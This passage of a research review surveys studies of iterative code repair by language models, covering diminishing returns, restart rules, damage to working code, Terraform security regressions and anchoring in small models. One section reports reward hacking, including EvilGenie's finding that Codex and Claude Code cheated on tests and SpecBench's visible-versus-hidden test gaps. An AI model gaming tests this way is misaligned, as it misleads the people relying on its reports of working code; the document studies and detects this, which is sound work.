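A model usually fixes a failing program in the first round or two, or not at all. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 conference paper, followed programs written by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ten repair attempts. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP+ and the introductory and competition levels of APPS, in Python and Java. The first attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. After that attempt, the programs that eventually recovered were already 46 percentage points ahead of those that never did.

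Each model wrote several first drafts per task, which made it possible to tell hard tasks from unlucky drafts. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first draft for the same task had passed. Recovery therefore depended mainly on whether the model could solve the task. When it could, a new draft would often have worked too, so these recoveries are weak evidence that repair is better than resampling.

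Many of the other programs never changed. When the model received only a critique, it returned the same wrong program in all ten attempts for about 38% of the programs that failed to recover. With the full history of earlier attempts in the prompt, the figure was about 49%. Researchers call this tendency anchoring. Keeping the history in the prompt, as Self-Refine also does, didn't raise the recovery rate, and it lowered the rate by 7.5 points on the competition problems.

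### How quickly the gains shrink

Other repair systems show the same early peak. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (*Is Three the Magic Number?*, 2026) ran five of them for up to ten repairs each, using Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage by which each repair increased the number of completed tasks, averaged over the three models.

| Task and system | 1st repair | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
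|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, plain chat loop | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| Writing tests, CASCADE | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval, INTERVENOR | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Translating code, LDB | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| MBPP, OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| MBPP, OpenCodeInterpreter, tests only in the feedback | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

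The last two rows come from the same system on the same problems. When the first prompt left out the tests, the first repair multiplied the number of solved problems almost tenfold. MBPP's descriptions often omit details that the tests contain, such as the function's name, so most of that gain probably came from giving the model those details rather than from debugging. A large gain in the first round can mean that the first prompt was incomplete.

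Newer models also make most of their successful repairs early. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) took faulty Python programs that GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open models had failed to fix on the first try, and gave the models up to five more attempts, with a failing test each time. Most of the successful repairs came in the first two of these. Reasoning models may benefit from more rounds. In Zhang and Kothari's ten-round experiment on LeetCode problems, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily, while the models without extended reasoning levelled off early.

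### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, turned this pattern into a rule for when to restart. They first measure how effective each attempt is. The appendix to *The Debugging Decay Index* defines this as the number of problems solved at that attempt divided by the number still unsolved before it. They then fit an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

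Here *t* is the number of repairs so far, E₀ is the success rate of the first program, and λ is the rate of decay. A larger λ means that repair stops working sooner. The number of repairs after which effectiveness has fallen by θ percent is

t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

rounded up to a whole number. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11. A 50% loss gives 0.693/1.11, or 0.62, which rounds up to one repair. An 80% loss gives 1.609/1.11, or 1.45, which rounds up to two. At the chosen point, the system clears the conversation and gives the model only the original task.

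The researchers fitted the curve to 18 models on HumanEval. It fitted 13 of them very well, one fairly well and three poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no curve, because it solved 93.9% of the problems at the first attempt and the rest almost immediately. They then tested restarts on nine models, with six programs per problem in every condition. These are the percentages solved by six of the nine:

| Model | No restart | Restart after a 50% loss | Restart after an 80% loss |
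|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

The earlier restart let Llama solve 16 more of the 164 problems. Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer with the earlier restart but more with the later one. Restarting also saved tokens in some cases. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 used about 89,000 on average instead of 108,000, probably because its prompts no longer included the old conversation.

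The experiment has no condition with six fresh programs, so it can't show whether the repairs before and after the restart helped. It also has no condition in which every model restarts after a fixed number of repairs, such as two, so it is hard to tell whether the formula's choice of when to restart helped.

The decay curve would fall even if the model didn't get worse at debugging, because the easy problems are solved first and leave the loop. In the earlier mixed benchmark, each attempt has an 80% chance of solving a problem in one half and no chance in the other. With only fresh attempts, measured effectiveness falls from 40% to 13% to 3% over the first three, although every attempt is as good as the first. Some of the measured decay surely has this cause. A restart helps only with problems that the model could solve but is stuck on because of a bad draft.

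### Damage to working programs

A loop with no reliable stopping signal also edits programs that already work. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) measured this with 40 human-written C++ submissions, some correct and some faulty, for each of 20 competition problems. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to fix any bugs in a program, without showing the model the task description, tests or earlier versions. Each output became the next input, and they graded every version with hidden tests, an average of 23 per problem.

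The models either rewrote the whole program or replaced one passage to fix the most important bug. The table gives the percentage chance that one round turned a faulty program into a correct one (repair) or a correct one into a faulty one (damage). The figures cover every round of a run under greedy decoding, so a program that started correct could be damaged and later repaired.

| Model and type of edit | Started correct: repair | Started correct: damage | Started faulty: repair | Started faulty: damage |
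|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one passage | 6.2 | 29.3 | 2.3 | 26.1 |
| Gemini, whole program | 4.0 | 16.5 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen, one passage | 4.1 | 42.4 | 0.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen, whole program | 1.6 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

Damage was more likely than repair in every case except one, when Gemini rewrote whole programs that had started out faulty. The effect over many rounds follows from the two rates:

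Next share right = share right × (1 − damage rate) + share wrong × repair rate

If the rates stay constant, the share of correct programs moves towards repair rate / (repair rate + damage rate), whatever the starting share. With Gemini's rates from the first row, a set in which 90% of programs are correct falls to 64% after one round and 48% after two, and eventually settles at 17%. The real rates aren't constant, because many programs reach a version that the model leaves alone.

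Other repair runs never settle on one program. In one run, Gemini changed a length from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round, giving a confident explanation each time. Such cycles were much more common when the model edited one passage at a time, and some alternated indefinitely between a correct and an incorrect program. A model can't notice that it is repeating itself if it can't see earlier versions of the program. Showing it those versions therefore has a use here that it lacked in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, where test results already showed which programs were wrong.

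Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen's activations that corresponds to classifying code as buggy. Pushing the activations away from it stopped all editing, so correct programs stayed intact but faulty ones went unfixed. The adjustment changes how likely the model is to edit without improving its ability to distinguish correct code from faulty code.

These two modest models had little information to work with. The danger is much smaller when a model has the task description and real test results. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compared two repair methods, Self-Debug and Self-Refine, using seven models and three Python benchmarks. Each method got one round to repair the same starting programs. Self-Debug, which uses execution feedback, improved the score in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in none. Self-Refine,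 which doesn't use execution feedback, lowered the score in 16 and improved it in four.

Leaving out the task description can also hurt repeated repair. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, asked four models to improve their own code over 12 turns, showing them only their previous answer. Claude Sonnet 4 solved up to 90% of 50 data-science problems on the first turn, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth, while the code kept growing. Format may explain part of the drop. These problems ask for a short snippet that fits into existing code, and a model that can no longer see the instructions may turn the snippet into a complete program.

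Bad advice can do damage that later rounds don't undo. In each of up to five rounds, Jaiswal and colleagues gave the model repairing the code a failing test and a plausible but wrong instruction written by GPT-5.1 Codex. Models mostly recognized such instructions as wrong when asked about them separately, but still followed them during repair. The researchers then withdrew the bad advice and gave each model five more rounds with test feedback. Most programs still passed no more tests than the original faulty version. The experiment included only problems on which the model had already made the code worse, and those were probably hard ones. Even so, going back to the original version would have removed the damage.

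### Security regressions in Terraform code

Tests of a program's output can also miss security problems that repairs introduce. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied these problems in Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure such as servers, storage and access rules. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote configurations for 458 tasks and revised them up to five times. Terraform's own validator reported invalid code, and Checkov, a static analyser, reported insecure settings. The researchers looked for security regressions, which are cases where any of 30 security checks passed before a revision and failed after it.

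Agyekum and Santos found at least one regression in 13.8% of 5,968 runs, but in only 3.3% under a stricter definition. The figures differ because one check can apply to several parts of a configuration. If two storage buckets are encrypted and a revision leaves one of them unencrypted, the first definition counts a regression, but the stricter one doesn't because the check still passes for the other bucket. Agyekum and Santos treat most of the difference as a measurement artifact and regard 3.3% as the defensible figure, but a newly unencrypted bucket is still a real loss for someone who runs the configuration.

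Both percentages also understate the risk for runs that went through repair. The 5,968 runs contain only 4,440 pairs of consecutive versions where both versions have security results, so at least 1,528 runs had no pair in which a regression could appear. Among runs with at least one such pair, the rates are at least 18.5% and 4.4%.

Large rewrites were the main warning sign of a regression. Revisions with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others, and in 79% of the revisions with a regression, the model had added, removed or replaced whole resources. About 37% of the regressions disappeared later in the run, usually in the next round. Studies that report only the score of the best version so far can't show these regressions, because that score never falls.

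The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% for the first version to 83.1% after three revisions and 83.4% after four, then fell to 82.6% after five. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three. The small gain from the fourth revision supports that advice better than the drop after the fifth, because runs that pass every check leave the loop, so the average after five revisions covers only the more difficult ones.

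The Terraform study contrasts its figures with work by Shukla and colleagues on C and Java, in which the number of vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The Terraform figures count affected runs rather than vulnerabilities, so the comparison doesn't show that Terraform is safer to repair.

### Passing the visible tests without solving the task

A wrong program may pass the visible tests because of an honest mistake, such as a fix that is too narrow, or because of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

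Repeated feedback makes it more likely that a wrong program will pass the visible tests. The model learns more about what the tests check from each failed test, and the loop stops at the first program that passes, even if it is wrong. The share of accepted programs that are wrong can also rise in later rounds. Suppose the first repair round correctly fixes 30 of 100 failing programs, while three others pass the visible tests but are wrong. Then about 9% of the accepted programs are wrong. If a later round, with only hard tasks left, produces three correct fixes and three false ones, half of the programs accepted in that round are wrong.

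In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) found that patches that passed a model-written test only after repair rounds failed the project's hidden tests more often than patches that passed immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a patch and a test for each of 449 GitHub issues. Of the 229 patches that passed their test immediately, 50 (22%) failed the hidden tests. The other 220 went through up to 15 rounds in which the model could revise the patch or the test. Only 22 then passed, and 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests. Two previously correct patches also broke, leaving a net gain of five resolved issues. GPT-4o's results were similar, and 13 of its 22 newly passing patches failed the hidden tests.

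Telling the model only whether its patch passed, without showing it the test, made little difference. Better tests helped more, and when the researchers used the project's own hidden tests as feedback, only 5.8% of Claude's passing patches broke something else. The 64% therefore reflects poor tests and difficult issues as well as any tendency to fit the code to the test.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in current coding agents on 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check the same features in combination, as the specification requires. Nearly all the agents' programs passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the largest gaps grew by about 27 points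 for each tenfold increase in code length.

The gap persisted throughout the search, and for Codex and Claude Code it typically widened in the later steps. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is probably too broad. Ordinary unfinished software also has features that work separately but fail together, and pass rates alone aren't enough to distinguish it from reward hacking.

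In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) looked for explicit cheating instead, using LiveCodeBench problems in an environment that made cheating easy. They observed it in both Codex and Claude Code. A language model that reviewed the agents' work detected the clear cases well, and hidden tests added little. Hidden tests are still better for detecting the more common failure, in which the agent doesn't try to cheat but its program is wrong.

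### When to stop and when to restart

No study has tested a complete set of stopping rules, but the results support these:

- **Stop when the tests pass.** Asking a model to look for further bugs without new evidence puts working code at risk, especially if the model is small or can't see the task description.
- **Save every version and rerun all earlier checks.** If a revision breaks something, the loop can continue, since the next round often repairs it, but the system should return the best version and not the latest. A sudden large rewrite deserves a closer look.
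- **Restart at once if a program comes back unchanged or repeats an earlier version.** Under greedy decoding, the same prompt will go on producing the same answer. A comparison of the programs' text is enough to detect this.
- **Otherwise, restart after two or three repairs, with only the original task in the prompt.** The risk appears small: the worst result of a restart in Adnan and Kuhn's experiment was the loss of one problem in 164. A reasoning model that is still passing more tests each round can reasonably have longer.
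- **Give up on the current approach when several independent drafts have all failed.** More rounds are then unlikely to help. The model probably needs something it doesn't have, such as a missing requirement, a relevant file, or help from a stronger model or a person.
- **Keep some tests out of the loop and run them once at the end.** If the program fails them and the results go back to the model, they have become visible tests, and the next version needs new ones.

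## Prompted self-repair in small models

Small models run on a laptop or a cheap server, often where nobody can retrain them, so a repair loop that needs only a prompt would suit them. Researchers disagree about whether it works. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* that models with about a billion parameters struggle to revise their code when given only a prompt. Johin Johny Arimbur concluded in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* that recent models succeed with only a prompt, even at 8 billion parameters.

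The two studies tested slightly different things. Cho and colleagues gave their models no test results. Arimbur provided test results, but mostly compared repair with a single attempt. Small models usually gain by that measure, but they do much worse when repair is compared with new attempts from scratch.

### Gains over a single attempt

Arimbur used plain zero-shot prompts. The model first received a function's signature and description. If its program failed, it received the task again with the failed program and the error message, for up to four repairs under greedy decoding. All seven models improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on a 257-problem version of MBPP. Only one of the seven, Llama 3.1 8B, is small in the sense used here. These are its results, in percent:

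| Benchmark | First program | 1 repair | 2 repairs | 3 repairs | 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| MBPP | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, both gained 9.8 points on HumanEval by repairing 16 programs each. But Llama fixed only 30% of its 54 failures, while Gemini fixed 73% of its 22.

The kind of error made a large difference. Across all seven models, these are the shares of HumanEval failures that repair eventually fixed:

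| Error | Usual cause | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Name error | The program uses a variable or function that it never defines | About 77% |
| Syntax error | The program isn't valid Python | About 66% |
| Wrong output | The program runs, but its logic is faulty | About 45% |

A name error message identifies the missing name, but when the output is wrong, the model has to find the fault itself. Arimbur doesn't give repair rates by error type for each model. However, most failures were wrong outputs, and Llama repaired only 30% of its failures overall, so it probably repaired no more than 30% of its wrong outputs.

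The same tests produced the error messages and graded the programs, with no hidden tests. This may explain part of the larger gain on MBPP, where the short descriptions often leave out details that the tests contain.

Some repairs also corrected the format of a reply more than the program in it. The script that extracted code from each reply sometimes included the model's written reasoning, which made the program fail. Arimbur tested Qwen3 32B with and without its reasoning mode. Repair raised its score from 87.8% to 92.7% without reasoning and from 75.0% to 89.0% with it, so repair appeared to help almost three times as much with reasoning, even though the final score was lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gain on HumanEval, had the same problem. Arimbur doesn't report how many of the repairs were of this kind. Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning mode, so less of its gain probably came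 from format fixes, but on 50 harder problems from LiveCodeBench it solved only one more after repair, going from 10% to 12%.

Asking the small model to explain the error helped little. In a shorter experiment with two repairs, Llama 8B fixed 16 programs with the plain prompt and 19 when asked to work out the cause of the error step by step. The 70-billion-parameter Llama fixed 11 with the plain prompt and 20 with the step-by-step one, although its first programs varied somewhat between runs.

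With five fresh programs per problem, sampled at a higher temperature, Llama 8B solved 79.9% of HumanEval, five problems more than with one program and four repairs. Repair used fewer tokens by Arimbur's count, 195,000 against 219,000, but the count for fresh programs appears to include extra samples for problems already solved, as with the larger models. The repair loop wrote 341 programs, which would have taken about 91,000 tokens at the average length of the fresh samples.

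The result agrees with Adnan and Kuhn's restart experiment, in which the same model solved more problems when it discarded its work early than when it kept repairing it.

### Four kinds of retry

Verma designed an experiment to separate the value of the feedback from the value of another attempt. It used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, compressed to fit on one consumer graphics card, and the 378 tasks of MBPP+. Each model wrote one program per task with greedy decoding. After a failure, it had up to eight retries at temperature 0.8, and the prompt took one of four forms:

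- **Blind resampling:** the original task and nothing else.
- **Placebo:** the task, the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect.
- **Test output:** the task, the failed program and a failing input, with the expected and actual results.
- **Reflection:** the same as test output, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the number of output tokens in brackets.

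| Condition | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Blind resampling | 74.9 (63,000) | 77.8 (76,000) | 82.0 (49,000) |
| Placebo | 68.8 (90,000) | 70.9 (89,000) | 80.2 (59,000) |
| Test output | 68.8 (129,000) | 73.5 (84,000) | 81.0 (55,000) |
| Reflection | 68.8 (345,000) | 74.3 (284,000) | 82.8 (122,000) |

A repair loop with test output raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 56.6% on the first attempt to 68.8%, a gain of 12.2 points, or 46 tasks. Blind resampling scored 6.1 points higher than the loop and solved 23 more tasks. A study that compared repair only with a single attempt would report the gain without showing that resampling did better.

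The four conditions show where this loss came from. Trying again added 18.3 points, but showing the model its failed program lowered the score by 6.1 points, and adding the test output recovered none of them. The failing inputs came from the same tests that graded the programs, which should have favored the feedback.

At 7 billion parameters, the differences between methods were not statistically significant. Reflection scored highest, but it solved only three more tasks than resampling and used 2.5 times as many tokens. At 1.5 billion parameters, it used 5.5 times as many tokens as resampling and solved fewer tasks. Resampling used the fewest tokens at every size, partly because it succeeded sooner and could stop. About half of the total gain came in the first two retries.

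Compressing the model might have made it worse at using a long prompt, so Verma repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment at full precision. Repair with test output lowered the score by 6.3 points, compared with 6.1 for the compressed model.

### How strongly the failed program anchors the next one

Verma attributes this to anchoring. To measure it, Verma compared the text of consecutive programs on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. When the prompt included the failed program, average similarity was 0.30 to 0.38 higher than with blind resampling. Between 33% and 68% of these retries were nearly identical to the previous program (above 0.95), compared with 2–14% for resampling.

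Near-copies use up attempts. Suppose a fresh program solves a task 20% of the time. Eight fresh attempts then have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁸). If half of the retries are copies that can't succeed, the average chance per retry falls to 10%, and the chance of at least one success in eight falls to 57% (1 − 0.9⁸).

But a correct repair can also be very similar to the faulty program. The correct fix for `second_largest` only adds `set(` and a closing bracket. With the function's first line included, the faulty and correct versions have a similarity of about 0.95, so a perfect repair could count as a near-copy. Whether a small edit is the right repair depends on how close the earlier program is to a correct one.

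The similarity scores only partly predict which prompts work. Reflection made programs less alike than plain test output did, and at 3 and 7 billion parameters it solved the most tasks of the three prompts that included failed code. At 1.5 billion, it reduced similarity by 0.11 but didn't solve any more tasks. Similarity was nearly the same in the placebo and test-output conditions, so anchoring can't explain the small differences between them.

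Cho and colleagues observed even stronger copying without test results. When Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a wrong second answer, it had changed at most about 5% of its first answer in 93% of cases, compared with 32% of cases for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Llama-3.2-1B left its answer unchanged in 99% of cases. These were base models, which hadn't been tuned to follow instructions, and the prompts contained three worked examples.

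*A second model family*

Verma repeated the main comparison with two DeepSeek-Coder models. The penalty in the table is the difference between the placebo and blind resampling. The last column, calculated from Verma's figures, is this penalty divided by the number of tasks the first program failed, because only those tasks were retried.

| Model | First programs correct | Penalty, points of all tasks | Penalty per 100 failed tasks |
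|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, full precision | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, compressed | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 6 |

The penalty was smaller for models that wrote better first programs (correlation 0.96). Verma concludes that the penalty depends more on the quality of the first attempt than on model size or family, because a better model's failed program is a better starting point.

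Part of that correlation is automatic, because a model that fails more tasks has more retries in which to lose tasks. Per failed task, the four models with up to 3 billion parameters had similar penalties, and the two larger models had smaller ones. The 3-billion Qwen model and the 6.7-billion DeepSeek model had almost equally good first programs, but the Qwen model lost 17 tasks per 100 failures and the DeepSeek model lost 11. Size may therefore matter as well as the quality of the first programs, but six results aren't enough to separate the two effects.

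*Prompt length as an alternative*

A prompt that includes a failed program is also longer, and small models might do worse with any long prompt. To check, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the original prompt. None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant, and any true effect was probably under 3.5 points. This makes length a less likely cause, but the comparison isn't exact because the examples went into prompts for first attempts at every task, while the failed programs went into prompts for repeated attempts at tasks the model had already failed.

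### Retries on tasks that had already failed eight times

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, Mehmet İşcan tested three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on harder cases. These were 290 combinations of a model and a task from HumanEval+ or MBPP+ where the model had already written eight programs that all failed the public tests. The model then had four more attempts under each condition. A program counted as a success only if it passed the public tests and a further set that never appeared in any prompt.

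The test facts were up to six public tests that the program had failed, written as inputs and outputs. The placebo had the same layout and number of bullet points, but each bullet was a generic remark about requirements. İşcan added the instruction-only condition in a later run.

| Added to the task | Average prompt length, characters | Solved out of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 406 | 26 |
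| Instruction to write a corrected, different solution | 478 | 23 |
| Test facts | 655 | 15 |
| Failed program and instruction | 1,290 | 8 |
| Failed program, instruction and placebo | 1,476 | 11 |
| Failed program, instruction and test facts | 1,483 | 26 |

The failed program reduced the number of solved cases the most. Adding it together with the instruction lowered the number from 26 to 8, while the instruction alone made no detectable difference. Adding test facts made up for this loss. Prompts with test facts led to 15 more solved cases than placebo prompts of nearly the same length and layout, a statistically significant difference. Length alone therefore can't explain why the failed program was harmful.

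Given test facts without the program, the model solved only 15 cases, 11 fewer than with blind resampling, so the facts did not help on their own. When the program was included, they seem to have helped mainly by identifying what was wrong with code that would otherwise have misled the model.

Blind resampling and the full feedback prompt each solved 26 cases, but only six of these were the same. Two separate runs of blind resampling would also solve different cases, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would overlap. The small overlap between the two methods therefore isn't enough to conclude that they suit different tasks and that a system should use both.

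*Near misses*

İşcan then grouped the cases by how close the earlier programs had come to passing. The full feedback prompt solved eight fewer cases than resampling when none of the programs had passed a public test, but ten more when the best one had passed at least a third of them. This split wasn't part of the original plan, so İşcan ran a new experiment on 69 of the near misses.

In the new run, the full feedback prompt led to six more solved cases than resampling, a difference that could still be chance (p = 0.073), and only one more than the placebo. Any advantage apparently came from seeing a nearly correct program, whether or not the prompt included facts about its errors. A prompt with a detailed record of the program's execution, including exceptions and differences from the expected values, also led to just one more solved case than its placebo.

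### A placebo test of prompts and adapters

In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) tested whether a more elaborate system could use error information. The experiment used 40 tasks that had been difficult for Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, with four programs per task in each condition.

The first half tested prompts. A controller recorded errors, learned which ones mattered, and chose among six kinds of repair prompt. The main placebo kept the task and layout but replaced the error information with neutral text. Another control used error information from a different task.

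The second half put the error information into the model's weights through an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. İşcan trained one adapter on 1,964 failed programs with their real errors, and a placebo adapter on the same data with the errors shuffled between tasks.

| Condition | Tasks solved out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Prompts: learning controller | 10 |
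| Prompts: neutral text | 12 |
| Prompts: errors from another task | 8 |
| Prompts: controller that stopped learning | 7 |
| Weights: adapter with real errors | 8 |
| Weights: adapter with shuffled errors | 10 |
| Weights: no adapter | 8 |

Neither method showed a benefit from the real errors. The placebos came out ahead by two tasks both times, a difference well within chance. The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, since İşcan designed it to detect differences of about four or five tasks. It also used only public tests. İşcan had planned to run the hidden ones if the first stage succeeded.

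Both adapters fitted their training data almost perfectly, even though the errors in one set belonged to the wrong tasks, which suggests that they memorised the examples. A larger or more varied training set might have had a different effect, so this result is only weak evidence against training in general.

Model size made a bigger difference than any of these conditions. In an earlier stage of the work, a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved 27.5% of 40 tasks with at least one of several sampling settings, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 60% of the same tasks.

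### Why the placebo results differ

Verma found no detectable benefit from test output over a placebo, while İşcan's first study found a clear one. Verma retried every task after one failure and allowed eight more attempts. İşcan chose tasks the model had already failed eight times, allowed four more attempts and showed up to six failed tests. Verma's placebo was a short notice, while İşcan's matched the layout of the real feedback.

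The results are closer when expressed as a share of the unsolved cases. İşcan's 15 extra successes are 5% of the 290 unsolved cases. Verma's six comparisons range from no difference to a benefit of 7%, and none favors the placebo. Each was too small to be statistically significant by itself, but together they are compatible with a modest benefit of the size İşcan found.

Both researchers tested Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, and their results for it hardly differ. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, test facts gave the model a net gain of only three cases out of 71. The other 12 cases of net gain came from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B.

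İşcan's result isn't very stable either. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo did slightly better than the test facts, and in the follow-up on near misses the lead was only one. The counts for individual rounds also varied a lot by chance. Blind resampling produced 4, 4, 7 and 11 new successes in its four rounds, and the increase must be luck because the model received the same prompt every time. After two rounds, the full feedback prompt led blind resampling by 17 to 8, so a two-round study would have found a large advantage for feedback.

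The two agree that, for models of this size, repairing a failed program without useful feedback works worse than starting over, and that test results can at best make repair as effective as resampling.

### Self-critique without test results

Cho and colleagues tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could find its own mistakes on 500 MBPP problems without running the code. The simplest method asked the model to correct any error in its first program, without revealing whether there was one. They also tried Self-Refine and SETS, which samples 20 programs and has the model verify and correct them. In two further conditions, GPT-4.1 gave the feedback or did the verification instead. All figures are percentages of the full set of problems, and the first score for SETS is the average over its samples.

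| Method | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 43.8 | 44.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Self-Refine | 43.8 | 38.2 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Self-Refine, feedback from GPT-4.1 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| SETS | 39.3 | 38.8 | – | – |
| SETS, verification by GPT-4.1 | 39.3 | 49.8 | – | – |

The simple request did little harm because the model hardly changed anything. Self-Refine produced more changes, and the harmful ones outnumbered the helpful ones three to one.

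In SETS, the model judged its own programs correctly only 42% of the time, mainly because it approved 89% of them and most were wrong. It rejected about 12% of the wrong programs and 9% of the right ones, so a rejection was weak evidence that a program was wrong. GPT-4.1 rejected 66% of the wrong programs and 20% of the right ones.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* cites similar evidence from Song and colleagues (2025), who studied the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's results improve when it filters its answers using its own judgement. For models of 0.5 billion parameters, the gap was zero or negative.

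More surprisingly, feedback from GPT-4.1 still left Self-Refine below its starting point. Part of the reason may be the wording of the prompt, which called for a suggestion from the critic every time, even when the program was correct. The feedback did raise the share of repaired programs from 2.8% to 7.0%. If the loop had left the correct programs unchanged, the final score would have been 50.8%.

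These baselines therefore don't show whether small models can repair code from a zero-shot prompt. The models weren't instruction-tuned, most prompts included worked examples, and the loop didn't use test results to determine when to stop. The baselines do show that a model of this size shouldn't decide whether its own program needs repair.

### Which explanation fits

Poor critique explains why small models gain so little without tests, but not why showing them a failed program makes the next attempt worse. A model that couldn't diagnose the error at all could still ignore the failed program and start over, with the same chance of success as if it had never seen it.

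Diagnosis is clearly a limit for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In ConvCodeWorld, Llama 3.1 8B solved twice as many problems with advice from an expert who had seen the solution as with all the test results. The model could evidently carry out corrections that it couldn't work out itself. It is less certain that diagnosis is the limit below 3 billion parameters, where GPT-4.1's suggestions led to few successful repairs. GPT-4.1 hadn't seen the solution, so its advice may also have been worse than the expert's.

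Anchoring is the best explanation for the harm. It fits the near-copies in Verma's experiment and the drop from 26 successes to 8 in İşcan's. A 2023 study by Dinh and colleagues, which İşcan cites, also supports this explanation, since models did worse when their prompt contained buggy code to complete than when it contained no such code. But nobody in these studies looked inside the models to see how the failed program affects the next one. Anchoring also can't explain why test facts alone did worse than blind resampling, because that prompt contained no failed program. That difference could be due to chance, or small models may be easily distracted by some kinds of extra material.

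Poor instruction following is hard to separate from anchoring. İşcan's prompt asked for a different solution, so a model that returns the old one has failed to follow it. Poor instruction following probably explains some of the extreme copying by Cho and colleagues' base models. But Verma's models had been tuned to follow instructions, and at least a third of their retries were still near-copies.

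Anchoring to a first draft can be useful when the program needs one small change, but it wastes the attempt when the algorithm is wrong. İşcan's results for near misses give some support to this view, as does the near tie between repair and resampling at 7 billion parameters.

For an instruction-tuned model below 3 billion parameters, the better default is to resample without including the failed program in the prompt, at least when tests are available to identify a correct program. A system could make an exception for a program that already passes many of the tests, though there is little evidence for doing so. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the choice affects accuracy less, and resampling usually takes less compute.

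The small models in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, and none reasons at length before answering. Newer ones may be better critics. On CodeJudgeBench, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B did better than a judge with 70 billion parameters. An experiment like Verma's on such a model would show whether better judgement is enough to make the failed program worth keeping.

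## Training models to critique and repair

Prompting does not change a model's parameters, so a small model that tends to copy its failed program will keep doing so. Training can change that tendency. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, such as corrected programs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

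Training can raise a model's final score without improving its repair, because the model may write better first programs. Suppose training raises the share of correct first programs from 40% to 50%, and repair adds 5 points both before and after training. The final score rises from 45% to 55%, entirely because the first programs are better.

### Learning from repairs that passed the tests

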